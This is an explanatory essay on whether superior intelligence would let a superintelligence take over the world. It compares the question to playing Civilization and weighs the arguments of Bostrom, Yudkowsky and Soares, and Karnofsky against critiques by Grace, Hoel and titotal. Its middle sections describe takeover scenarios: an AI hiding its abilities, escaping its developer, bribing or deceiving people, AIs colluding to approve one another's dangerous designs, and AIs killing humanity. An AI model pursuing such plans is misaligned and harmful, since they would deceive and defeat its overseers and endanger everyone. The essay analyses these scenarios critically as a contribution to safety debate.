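# Does Greater Intelligence Bring Strategic Success? Superintelligence as a Strategy-Game Player

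## What it means to treat a superintelligence as a strategy-game player

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many arguments that such a system could bring catastrophe depend on the claim that its plans against people would succeed because it would be so much more intelligent than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), holds a version of this view, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The claim is the middle step in Quillette's (2024) outline of Bostrom's reasoning, in which a rapid "intelligence explosion" produces the first superintelligence, that system attains a "decisive strategic advantage", and doom is the likely default.

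The sufficiency claim is that intelligence, if high enough, is all a plan against the world needs to succeed. This can be pictured as a game of Civilization, a long strategy game about building an empire, with the superintelligence as a superb player and humanity as a poor one. If the superintelligence is intelligent enough, it wins on any map. Critics doubt this. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, imagines takeover as a strategy game called "Conquer the World" and argues that no strategy would let a lone agent reliably win, because the agent has limited data and its opponents already hold almost everything.

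In this dispute, intelligence means skill at predicting what will happen, including the results of each action one might take, and at choosing the actions that best serve one's goal. Strategic success is getting the result one wanted when others want something else and can act to prevent it. A general can predict and choose well and still lose because he has half as many soldiers as his opponent. Feedback is the information an agent gets by acting and observing the result. A cook gets feedback by tasting the soup, but not by writing a recipe for a kitchen he has never seen. Headroom is how far performance at a task could improve beyond that of today's best humans. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because any careful adult already plays it perfectly, while multiplying long numbers had a lot, as calculators showed.

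### How a game of Civilization works

The first Civilization computer game appeared in 1991. The player leads a people from 4000 BCE, when it amounts to a few tribespeople and huts, towards the present day (Slocombe, *Playing Games with Technology*). Each turn, the player gives orders to every city and every unit (a band of warriors, a ship, a group of settlers), and then the rivals do the same. A game of Civilization VI can run past 300 turns, according to *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems built on the game.

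*Terra Nova* (McInroe, 2025) describes a research environment modelled on Civilization V. Six players each start with one group of settlers and one band of warriors, and most of the map is hidden. Each player first decides whether to found a capital on the spot or spend turns looking for a better site. Land stays visible once a unit has explored it, but players see foreign armies and new foreign cities only while one of their own units or cities has them in sight.

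Cities support research, which follows a technology tree, a chart of inventions in which each one requires certain earlier ones. In Terra Nova, a player cannot start researching Engineering without Mathematics, Masonry, the Wheel and four other technologies. New technologies bring new buildings and units, so a player who falls behind in research may soon have only spears against an opponent's rifles.

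A player wins by meeting any one of several victory conditions set by the rules. Terra Nova has four. A science victory requires researching the necessary technologies and building every part of a space shuttle: three boosters, an engine, a cockpit and a stasis chamber. A domination victory requires sacking every rival's capital. A culture victory requires tourism that exceeds each rival's accumulated culture, and a diplomatic victory requires 12 votes for World Leader at a congress that meets every 30 turns. Civilization VI has six conditions, adding religion and total score.

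### What the game supplies and the world does not

The rules of Civilization are fixed, and a player can look them up. Slocombe points out that the technology tree never changes during play and that no technology exists outside it. He gives the example of a player who has researched Computers but cannot use them to create artificial intelligence, because the designers did not include it in the tree. A planner in the real world has no such rulebook, and clever opponents find moves that nobody had listed.

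The player also knows what a technology will do before researching it. Soren Johnson, lead designer of Civilization IV, defended this to Ghys in *Technology Trees*. He said players need "a strong sense of deterministic progression", so that spending a certain number of turns on gunpowder leads to musketeers, who give an advantage in combat by a certain year. Research in the game carries no risk and has no dead ends, whereas real research programmes frequently fail, and those that succeed often produce something other than what their funders intended.

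The designers could promise all this because they were working backwards from history. Johnson told Ghys that he listed some 80 innovations on slips of paper, pinned them to a cork board and joined them with rubber bands. Even with hindsight, the order is hard to settle. Slocombe finds that Civilization II puts Miniaturization before Computers, while Civilization III reverses the order. Someone planning the next fifty years of technology has to guess, without hindsight, which advances will lead to which.

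Strategy games also give the player obedient subjects. Ghys calls the player's control over them "godlike", and Slocombe notes that the games treat a civilization as one homogeneous society working towards one goal. In the real world, anyone has to act largely through other people, who may misunderstand instructions, bargain over them, leak them or quit. A superintelligence might narrow this gap by working through copies of itself and through machines, though it would first have to gain control of the machines.

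The game's rules define victory in advance, and Andrews and colleagues give their AI players a tool that reports their progress towards it whenever they call it. Outside the game, there is no set list of victory conditions and no final turn. A group that seizes a capital must then hold it, feed its people, and deal with anyone who doesn't accept the result.

Last, a player can start again. Andrews and colleagues use fixed saved games and fixed random seeds so that different AI systems can face the same start, although the games may then unfold differently. McInroe released 10,000 maps and software that runs many games side by side. A player who has lost a hundred times on similar maps has feedback from a hundred games, but a planner trying to take over the world has no earlier attempts to learn from, at least none on the same scale. Simulations and small trials can replace some of that missing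 experience, and how well they do so depends on how much the planner already knows.

### What the two share

Civilization still resembles the world in ways that chess does not, which is presumably why the comparison is tempting.

Players have incomplete information. In *CivRealm* (2024), a research version of a free Civilization-style game, they typically learn only what their own units and cities discover, much as a government learns about its neighbours through embassies and spies. In Terra Nova, a player can infer that somebody has researched a technology but cannot see who.

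Rivals have plans that a player must infer from limited evidence. Rivals are also useful as trading partners. McInroe reports that players who make no trade deals quickly fall behind those who do, so even a player set on conquest spends much of the game cooperating.

Early choices limit later ones. The benefit of a well-placed city may take hundreds of turns to appear. A player who invests in culture gives up science and armies, and finds it harder to change course later. At a single decision, a Terra Nova player can choose among about 10^745 combinations of orders, far more than any computer could list, so even a player who knows the rules perfectly must rely on judgement. Knowing the game is not enough to win it. The language models that Andrews and colleagues tested won 3 of 23 full games.

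### Two versions of the claim

The sufficiency claim has a strong version and a weak one, and it is easy to start with one and end up defending the other.

In the strong version of this view, a sufficiently intelligent agent can make good plans just by thinking about the data it already has, and those plans will work with little or no testing. Suppose a superintelligence wants a particular candidate to win a national election. It reads the available polls, newspapers and psychology papers, works out what to say to which voters and which party officials to approach, and the campaign goes roughly as planned.

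On the weak version, a more intelligent agent will gather the data, resources and practice it needs faster than others can stop it. In the same election, the AI's first messages might fail to persuade voters. It would then earn money online, buy polling data, test thousands of variants on small groups of voters and drop the ones that fail. It would win before the other parties realised who was running the campaign.

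Hoel objects that nobody, however clever, could cure cancer without doing experiments, because the necessary data are missing. This is a serious problem for the strong version, but a defender of the weak version can accept it, since the AI in the second story does run experiments. A critic of the weak version has to argue instead that the AI would be slowed down or stopped. For example, some experiments might take years whoever designs them, or an agent might be unable to collect enough money and laboratories without somebody noticing.

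Hoel makes a similar argument, writing that humanity starts with bases covering the entire map and the superintelligence starts with a single unit. One reader replied under the essay that people might give AI systems control voluntarily, by letting them make more and more decisions because they make them well. Humanity's head start would then shrink without any conflict. Whether the weak version is true therefore depends on what the other players do as well as on how intelligent the AI is.

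### Why a single scale invites the picture

Skill in competitive games can be measured on a single scale. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the expected score, so a player rated 400 points higher should take about 91% of the available points. If intelligence also lies on a single scale, with a mouse, a child, a professor and a superintelligence at successively higher levels, then the gap between any two of them already decides any conflict between them. From there, it is easy to picture the future as a match between a grandmaster and a beginner.

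*Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, a paper on whether superintelligent machines would play games with humans, explicitly assumes that greater cognitive ability would put a superintelligence in the position of an adult towards a child, an expert towards a novice, or a human towards an animal. These relations are less alike than they seem. An expert beats a novice from an equal start through skill alone, whereas an adult also has money, control of the home and legal authority over the child, mostly from being born earlier.

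Whether a superintelligence counts as a master strategist depends partly on how intelligence is defined. One question in the show notes of a Clearer Thinking podcast episode is what follows if intelligence includes "persuasion, strategy, manipulation, planning, and technological invention". Under that definition, a superintelligence is necessarily a master strategist, and the open question is whether it can win from its starting position.

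The games researcher Togelius (2023) argues that intelligence is a useful notion only within a narrow range of human settings. Animals have uneven abilities, some of them better than ours, and he sees no meaningful way to rank species by one number. He asks readers to imagine the smartest person they know with ten times the speed and memory. He thinks that person would ace IQ tests and probably program very well, but could not take over the world, because society does not work that way. Togelius suspects that many people who predict catastrophe show that AI will have one ability, assume that a different ability leads to disaster, and call both "intelligence".

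This is a good objection to anyone who reasons directly from examination scores to conquest, but it does less damage to the idea of superintelligence as defined above. A system that is ahead at nearly every cognitive task is ahead however we weight the tasks, so we don't need a single measure of intelligence to say so. But the definition doesn't specify how large the lead is at each task, and some tasks may leave less room for improvement than others. An AI could be centuries ahead of us in mathematics and only slightly better at predicting what a parliament will do next year. Treating a superintelligence as one very strong player obscures this possibility, because a player in a game has a single rating.

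### Superintelligence as a technology in Civilization V

In January 2018 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Cambridge group that studies threats to civilization and human survival, released a modification of Civilization V that adds superintelligence to the game. Shai Shapira developed it, and Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre, managed the project. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's *The creator of the Civilization V superintelligence mod on AI safety* (2018) points out that the superintelligence is a technology that can end the game for everyone, rather than one of the opponents.

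In the modification, a player wins the science victory by accumulating AI research points, which certain buildings generate, instead of by launching a spaceship. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* explains that every AI research centre on the map raises a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and every player loses. Safety laboratories slow the counter, but the technology for building them becomes available long after the technology for AI research. Players can also develop militarised AI, which strengthens their armies but increases the risk for everyone.

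Avin told MIT Technology Review that the Centre wanted to reach the public and to test its own concepts in a "restricted yet rich world simulator". In an interview for The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, he said that while playing he had been struck by how hard the risk is to manage for a player who is stuck between two aggressive neighbours and puts all their resources into fighting. The Rock, Paper, Shotgun reviewer was less convinced, because he was so far ahead of his rivals that he felt no pressure to cut corners. He also objected that the counter shows players exactly when disaster will strike, while much of the real danger comes from nobody knowing when it will.

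The modification can offer no evidence about the sufficiency claim, because the claim is one of its rules. Discovering superintelligence immediately leads to victory for the discoverer if it is under control, or to extinction if it is not. In the ordinary game, by contrast, a player who discovers gunpowder must spend further turns making musketeers and marching them to someone else's city before gunpowder wins anything.

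## The argument that enough intelligence wins

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the best-known account of how an AI would turn intelligence into control of the world. He compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and describes the abilities an AI would need to put us in the same position.

### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom allows that an AI may be better at some tasks than others. He lists six that would matter to an AI trying to take control, and says that an AI far ahead of humanity at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that intelligence amplification lets an AI raise its own intelligence, and that strategizing lets it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. The other four tasks are social manipulation, hacking, technology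 research and economic productivity.

An AI with only one of these abilities might use it to get the rest. If it is very good at AI research, for example, it could build itself the social skills it lacks. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that once a system can learn and so increase its own intelligence, all other intellectual abilities are within its "indirect reach". Togelius's complaint, that people show AI will have one ability and then assume another, is not quite fair to Bostrom, who gives a reason to expect one ability to lead to others. His reason is stronger for abilities an AI can practice entirely inside a computer, such as programming, than for abilities like persuading ministers, which it probably has to practice by talking to them.

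The superpowers are supposed to give the AI a decisive strategic advantage, which is a large enough lead in technology and other resources to completely dominate the world. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself until it has all six superpowers. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and aims, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Because the AI spends time gathering things it doesn't yet have, this scenario needs only the weak version of the sufficiency claim.

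In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) rewrote the central argument of Bostrom's book as a list of premises. One of them is that the first superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring everything on earth, including people, under its control. A superintelligence has the cognitive means more or less by definition, but it starts out as a program on somebody else's computers, and most of the disagreement is about how it would get the physical means.

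### Taking over through an internet connection

Yudkowsky put the case more strongly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Most items on the list explain why he expects us to fail at giving AI good goals, but a few are about AI's power.

He argues that much smarter minds would need less evidence than people do to reach a correct idea. There is a limit to how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence, since one bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the possible explanations. But he thinks this limit is very high, and elsewhere he imagines a superintelligence that gets most of the way to a theory of gravity from a few video frames of a falling apple.

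He then claims that a sufficiently powerful mind with a moderately good connection to the world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machinery. That machinery builds artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. The bacteria spread around the world on the wind, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

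Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find a plan at least as good, so showing that the beaker step would fail does not refute him. Still, the example commits him to the strong version of the argument, because the AI has no laboratory and nothing it orders comes back wrong.

He says explicitly that the AI would lack practice. In his view, nobody could train an AI to build nanotechnology, or machinery at the scale of molecules, by letting it fail a million times, so an AI able to build it must carry over what it learned from other tasks. In another item he describes a more patient AI, which keeps growing more capable and attacks only once it thinks another month of waiting is unlikely to teach it anything that would change its plan. That passage depends only on the weak version, since the AI can use the month to get whatever it lacks.

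Yudkowsky holds people to a different standard than AI. He thinks we could work out how to give AI the right goals if we had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that we will fail because we have to succeed on the first critical try. An AI attempting a takeover also gets only one critical try if people would shut it down after a failure. He can answer that the AI is far more intelligent and chooses when to act. But then its greater intelligence has to make up for the lack of retries, and he doesn't estimate how much more intelligent it would need to be.

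His best evidence is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics used to ask how anyone could know that even a superintelligence would solve that problem, and he notes that they ask less often now. The critics were too pessimistic, but AlphaFold 2's success depended on data as well as skill. It learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had already worked out by experiment.

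### Prediction, steering and a takeover story

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide intelligence into prediction and steering, which means choosing actions that bring about what you want. On this definition, a more intelligent agent has more control over outcomes, unless something other than skill limits it.

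They think a lack of skill holds us back in biology. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports their view that understanding the language of DNA and RNA is a bigger obstacle to making custom organisms than producing the tools. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to decipher it. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that make wood out of air, and conclude that a mind that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for its own purposes. This is the strong version of the argument again. A week leaves time for very few experiments on living things, even if a superintelligence designs them.

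The takeover story in the middle of the book depends on much less. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it, acquires money and computers, works through people it pays or deceives, and eventually has an engineered virus released. It has to hide while it obtains what it needs. The weak version of the argument still holds for a reader who rejects the guess about DNA but accepts this story.

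Understanding AI finds a tension between the book's account of DNA and its earlier chapters, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them and so cannot control what they get. They add that evolution, rerun from a similar start, would not produce the same peacock's tail, and that nobody, however clever, could predict the specifics. The reviewer asks why a superintelligence would be able to design new living systems in a week if some are that unpredictable. Both claims can be true, because an engineer can choose to build only the few things whose behaviour is predictable. But engineers usually learn which things those are by building some and watching them fail.

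### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares often use chess to explain why they are confident about the outcome but vague about the plan. If a club player plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, spectators can tell that Stockfish will win without being able to say what it will play on move 20. Anyone who could predict its moves throughout the game would play as well as it does.

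By the same reasoning, people who say "I can't see how an AI would do it" have shown little, since they couldn't see how Stockfish would beat them either. Yudkowsky adds in the MIRI list that even seeing the plan might not help. Someone from the thirteenth century who studied a correct design for an air conditioner would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know.

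This argument is sound for chess, where our confidence comes from a huge number of games between strong and weak players. Nobody has watched a superintelligence play against humanity, so to apply the conclusion there, we need reasons to think that the world resembles chess in the relevant ways.

The argument first requires enough headroom, meaning room to do better than people do. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, but he expects it to win in complicated domains that we understand badly, such as human minds. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace suggests that some tasks may have little headroom. Forks may already be 95% as good as forks can be, and better thinking may soon stop helping with chaotic systems such as the weather. She expects a lot of headroom where thinking time limits performance,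 or where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic. Overall, she guesses that there is plenty of headroom, but she calls it an open question.

A task can also be complicated and poorly understood without rewarding skill. Roulette is hard to predict, and a superintelligence that could see only the past results of a fair wheel would lose money like everyone else. So Yudkowsky's claim about human minds depends on there being regularities in people's behaviour that an AI could find and use, not only on our ignorance of those minds.

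The two sides must also start with resources that aren't too unequal. Chess players start with the same pieces, but Hoel and Understanding AI both object that a rogue AI would start far behind. Strong chess programs can beat people after giving up a piece or more, so skill does make up for some missing material, but nobody knows how large a disadvantage it can overcome outside chess.

The human player can also get help from AI. Understanding AI observes that anyone facing a chess engine can run a copy of the same engine, follow its advice and expect to win about half the time. The reviewer thinks the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly ahead of the smartest people, with rival laboratories a few months behind, so it would face humans advised by the next best AI. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently advanced AIs would make deals with one another that leave us out. If so, humans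 could not rely on the AI advising them. He imagines an AI that secretly wants to make staples submitting a dangerous design for review by an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips, which approves it in return for half the universe.

Finally, skill must carry over from task to task. Stockfish can only play chess. Yudkowsky believes that a fairly simple core of general intelligence underlies success in very different fields, and that this is how brains that evolved on the savannah got people to the Moon. A superintelligence meets much of this condition by definition. But the plan to take over the world may fail if any part of it fails. An AI that designed a perfect virus would still fail if it misjudged the one technician it needed.

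Some defenders think even a small lead would be enough. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* rejects the idea of an "AI God" with magical abilities and argues that an AI only has to make slightly but consistently better decisions than any group of people opposing it. The essay takes its numbers from a team computer game modelled on Dota 2, where an extra 1,500 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by about three. Average players have about 2,000 points and the best about 14,000, a gap of eight such steps. The best player's odds against an average player are therefore 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

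Those odds describe the large gap between an average player and the best in the world. One step gives odds of 3 to 1, so the better player still loses a quarter of the games. A slight edge becomes decisive only over many rounds. Someone with a 51% chance in each round wins a best-of-101 match about 58% of the time and a best-of-10,001 match about 98% of the time. An AI competing with us in business for decades would play many rounds, and it could lose thousands of them and still win overall. But an AI that people will switch off after its first exposed plot has to win nearly every round that could expose it.

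### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks we should worry even if no AI is ever a better strategist than a capable person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he sets superintelligence aside and assumes an AI that can do roughly what a human can do while working remotely at a computer.

His argument depends on training an AI taking far more computing than running it. He uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work. So the developer could use the computers that trained the AI to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more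 than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky doesn't assume that the AI is much more intelligent than its opponents, so his argument doesn't depend on there being room to improve on human ability. The chess argument no longer applies, because neither side is the stronger player. He also expects people to solve the problem of unequal resources by giving the AIs what they need, because running huge numbers of AI workers would be profitable. The AIs would then be like a Civilization player of ordinary skill with an enormous number of cities.

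However, he has to assume that the copies work together against us without giving themselves away, which an argument about a lone superintelligence would not need. He assumes this at the outset because he is asking what would happen if AIs attacked. He also considers that people who noticed the plot could attack the places where most of the servers were, so the AIs would need a "headquarters" that people could not easily shut down. They might persuade human allies to buy the property, or fake normal work on a company's servers while using them for something else. This is the weak version of the argument, with an account of how the AIs would gather money, buildings and allies.

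The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs, and Karnofsky treats it as a simplified example. But changing the result by a factor of ten in either direction wouldn't alter the argument much, since even 30 million copies would outnumber any company's research staff many times over. A bigger doubt is how much the extra copies would add, because hundreds of millions of copies of one mind share the same gaps in knowledge, and if one of them thinks a plan is good, the others will tend to agree.

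### Does anybody hold the strong version?

Defenders of the argument often say that critics attack a position nobody holds. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* concedes that "superintelligence is not omniscience". The essay responds to Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball argues that to take over the world, a superintelligence would need capital and knowledge that people hide, and would have to deal with systems that even it finds hard to predict and get past many procedures with human oversight.

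The essay's replies mostly fit the weak version. An AI need not predict complex systems perfectly if it handles them better than we do. It can get capital, as smaller systems already have. The experimental agent ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to, and another agent, Truth Terminal, built up over a million dollars in holdings by promoting a cryptocurrency on social media. An AI can also obtain hidden knowledge by hacking, bribery and deception. At least eight spies got into the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 nine engineers at the chipmaker TSMC were caught photographing confidential plans for its newest chips. Human overseers would help only if they knew what they were dealing with and could not be fooled.

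The spies and engineers show that secrets leak, but also that leaks require people in the right places, some of whom get caught. Ball also said that his confidence came from the combination of obstacles, whereas the essay takes them one at a time. If an AI had an 80% chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, it would overcome all four about 41% of the time. The obstacles are probably not independent, because an AI able to deceive a chip company's engineers could probably deceive a bank as well. That raises the combined chance, though never above the chance of overcoming the hardest obstacle.

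The same essay also returns to the strong version of the argument. In its thought experiment, an alien mind is locked in a data centre with much of humanity's knowledge while the rest of the world stands still. Ten thousand copies of the mind, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of thinking in a day. Readers are supposed to find it obvious that something formidable would come out. But in a frozen world, nobody can run a laboratory experiment or try a message on a voter. The copies can learn by testing software and one another, but otherwise the example relies on thought alone.

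The charge is about half right. Bostrom's scenario, Sable's story and Karnofsky's argument all work without the strong version. Yudkowsky's proteins in a beaker and the week for cracking DNA depend on it, so critics such as Hoel are answering something that people have written. Defenders who give up those passages also lose part of their argument, because a superintelligence that can kill everyone with its first order of proteins leaves no time for anyone to react. If it needs two years of failed experiments, they have to explain why nobody notices or why noticing doesn't help.

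### Grace's objection and the replies

Grace challenges the weak version as well. She asks why we should expect a lead in intelligence to beat leads in everything else, such as money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy. Suppose Charlotte is cleverer than David, but David starts with more control over the world. Grace sees no theoretical reason why Charlotte should end up with the larger share, since David can use his existing control to get more.

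She argues from daily life that the biggest differences in power don't look like differences in intelligence. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa is not a major force in the world. She makes a similar point about other species, giving the example that elephants do not rule gnats.

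People may be too alike in intelligence for such comparisons to show much. Grace addresses this objection with chess ratings. The best and worst human players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, while an amateur is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. If those figures are right, human ability covers a large part of the scale. But the second range is very wide, and she took it from guesses on a chess forum. Even a precise figure would only compare people with weaker players, not show how far above people a player could be.

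Grace also doubts that human power comes from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the world because he uses discoveries that other people made and saved up. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. So Grace expects an AI somewhat cleverer than any human to make a big difference to a few research projects, but not to build a private stock of technology better than everyone else's.

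She concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating, the abilities she thinks made us powerful. She also says that a set of AIs as capable as a million human civilizations could probably take over. She mainly disputes the step from "cleverer than the cleverest person" to "stronger than everyone together". Karnofsky supports that step by relying on the number of AIs rather than on their individual genius, but his argument requires that the AIs cooperate and that the proceeds of their work don't all go to their owners.

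*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that denying AIs rights and money would restrain them only if society enforced the rules harshly worldwide. Officials would have to detect whether any powerful person was secretly acting for an AI, while businesses would have strong reasons to keep working with AIs. The essay also predicts that AIs will reason perhaps 100 times faster than people, so human thinking speed would no longer limit research. It argues that technology has room to improve, citing ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in every living cell, as proof that nanotechnology is physically possible. Ribosomes do show that there is something valuable to find, but evolution found them by trial and error over an immense time, so they are little evidence of how quickly anyone could design a rival.

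Another reply is that developers have no reason to stop at an AI slightly better than a person. If this year's system is too weak to take over, a later one may be strong enough. By then, however, people will have had more practice at controlling AI and can use earlier systems as guards. The outcome depends on the later system's lead over those defences, and that lead may grow or shrink.

The *Cruxes* essay suggests that the disagreement may depend on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. If AI research by AIs speeds up AI research enough, Charlotte's advantage grows faster than David can use his money, and Bostrom's amplification superpower lets her gain the other abilities she needs. The essay says that models of this loop produce either stagnation or explosion, never slightly faster growth. Grace answers that loops of this kind run at very different speeds. Technology has helped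 people make better technology for centuries, so the argument for a takeover needs evidence that this particular loop is fast.

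## How much can be worked out from little data

The strong version of the sufficiency claim depends on how much an agent can learn from the data it already has. Yudkowsky argues in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that it could learn far more than people assume.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, about one every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as a string of bits. The flickering stops after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits, and physicists and cryptographers then spend ten years studying the string.

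The two surviving theories are that the bits are a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that they describe a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second message fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the automaton theory predicts. The third message forces a major revision of the physics, but from the fifth onwards the messages look almost exactly as people expect.

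Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curving of space and time. He adds that Newton's theory might rank higher, but general relativity would still be "under direct consideration". He says the superintelligence might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

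Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider relativity as a hypothesis, though people often repeat this as a claim that it would conclude relativity is true. A mind that knows a lot of mathematics could be considering thousands of theories, and having the right one among them does little to help it decide which to act on.

A summary from the LessWrong wiki, reprinted in the LessWrong rerun of *That Alien Message*, gives the more modest example of the first human to see an apple fall realising at once that the distance grows with the square of the time, which implies constant acceleration. Suppose three frames, a tenth of a second apart, show an apple that has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres. Constant acceleration fits these positions perfectly, but it would fit any three, because the formula has three adjustable numbers: the starting position, the starting speed and the acceleration.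 The fourth frame is the first that could prove the formula wrong, by showing the apple somewhere other than at 44.1 centimetres.

Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can rule out only so much, that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He uses Solomonoff induction to measure how much a mind could learn within these limits. This idealised method considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on the data. It needs infinite computing power, so it shows how much the data would allow a mind to learn rather than how much any machine could.

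Data matters more in the story than its moral suggests. A planet full of Einsteins holds a false theory for ten years and drops it only when new bits arrive. The senders turn out to be running the simulation in which these people live, and they think so slowly that three of their days last half a billion human years. The humans escape by reading the senders' physics papers, learning from their experiments, and persuading one sender to mix some vials. They have a vast amount of time to think, but they also get a great deal of information and help from outside.

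### titotal's reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He takes the passage to mean that the AI would give Newton's law a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after one frame of an apple and one of grass. That reading is stronger than Yudkowsky's wording. titotal reads it this way because he thinks merely writing down the equations would be no achievement, since a monkey at a typewriter could do it.

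He grants that the first few frames would teach the AI a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame suggests acceleration. The gains then shrink quickly, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20. More pixels don't help either if they record the wrong thing, as when a 400-megapixel camera has its lens cap on.

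Under Newton's law, all masses attract one another, so two apples should pull on each other as well as fall. titotal calculates that the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move roughly a billionth of a metre. (He gives less than a tenth of that distance, apparently because he forgot to divide by the apple's mass, but the correction doesn't change his conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force, so ordinary webcam footage would not reveal the attraction. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

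The camera shows two apples falling side by side without moving towards each other. Other explanations fit this at least as well as Newton's. The ground might push or pull everything with a constant force, or apples might have some unseen property like electric charge. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to believe in an object off screen about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in view.

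Another of titotal's alternatives is that the camera is in a steadily accelerating spaceship. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that someone in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence might well have the same idea while watching an apple. But Einstein also knew a great deal about light and electricity that isn't in the frames.

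At the end, titotal reveals that both of his sample pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from. He also concedes that, given the same experiments, an AI could have discovered the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did, and that no real AI would have only two frames to work with.

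### Why thinking longer doesn't always help

Bayes' rule gives the general reason. It describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, A and B, after seeing data D:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(D|A) / P(D|B))

The left side is the odds after seeing the data. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the data. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the data if A is true divided by their probability if B is true. If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of Newton and sees an apple fall in a way that both theories predict equally well is still at 3 to 1 afterwards, however long they think about it.

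For the apple, the predictions of Newtonian gravity and general relativity differ by a fraction of the order of GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This is about 7 × 10^-10, a little under one part in a billion. A webcam picture is about a thousand pixels high, so it can locate the apple to about one part in a thousand, which is about a million times too coarse to detect the difference.

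In principle, enough frames would make up for this, because random errors average out. But if each frame gave an independent measurement accurate to one part in a thousand, getting from even odds to 20 to 1 would take about six trillion frames, or more than 6,000 years of video at 30 frames a second. Even that assumes nothing pushes the apple consistently one way. The force of titotal's breeze is about 2% of the apple's weight, some 20 million times the effect the AI is looking for. And an AI that didn't know the Earth's mass could explain the same fall with Newton's theory and a very slightly heavier Earth.

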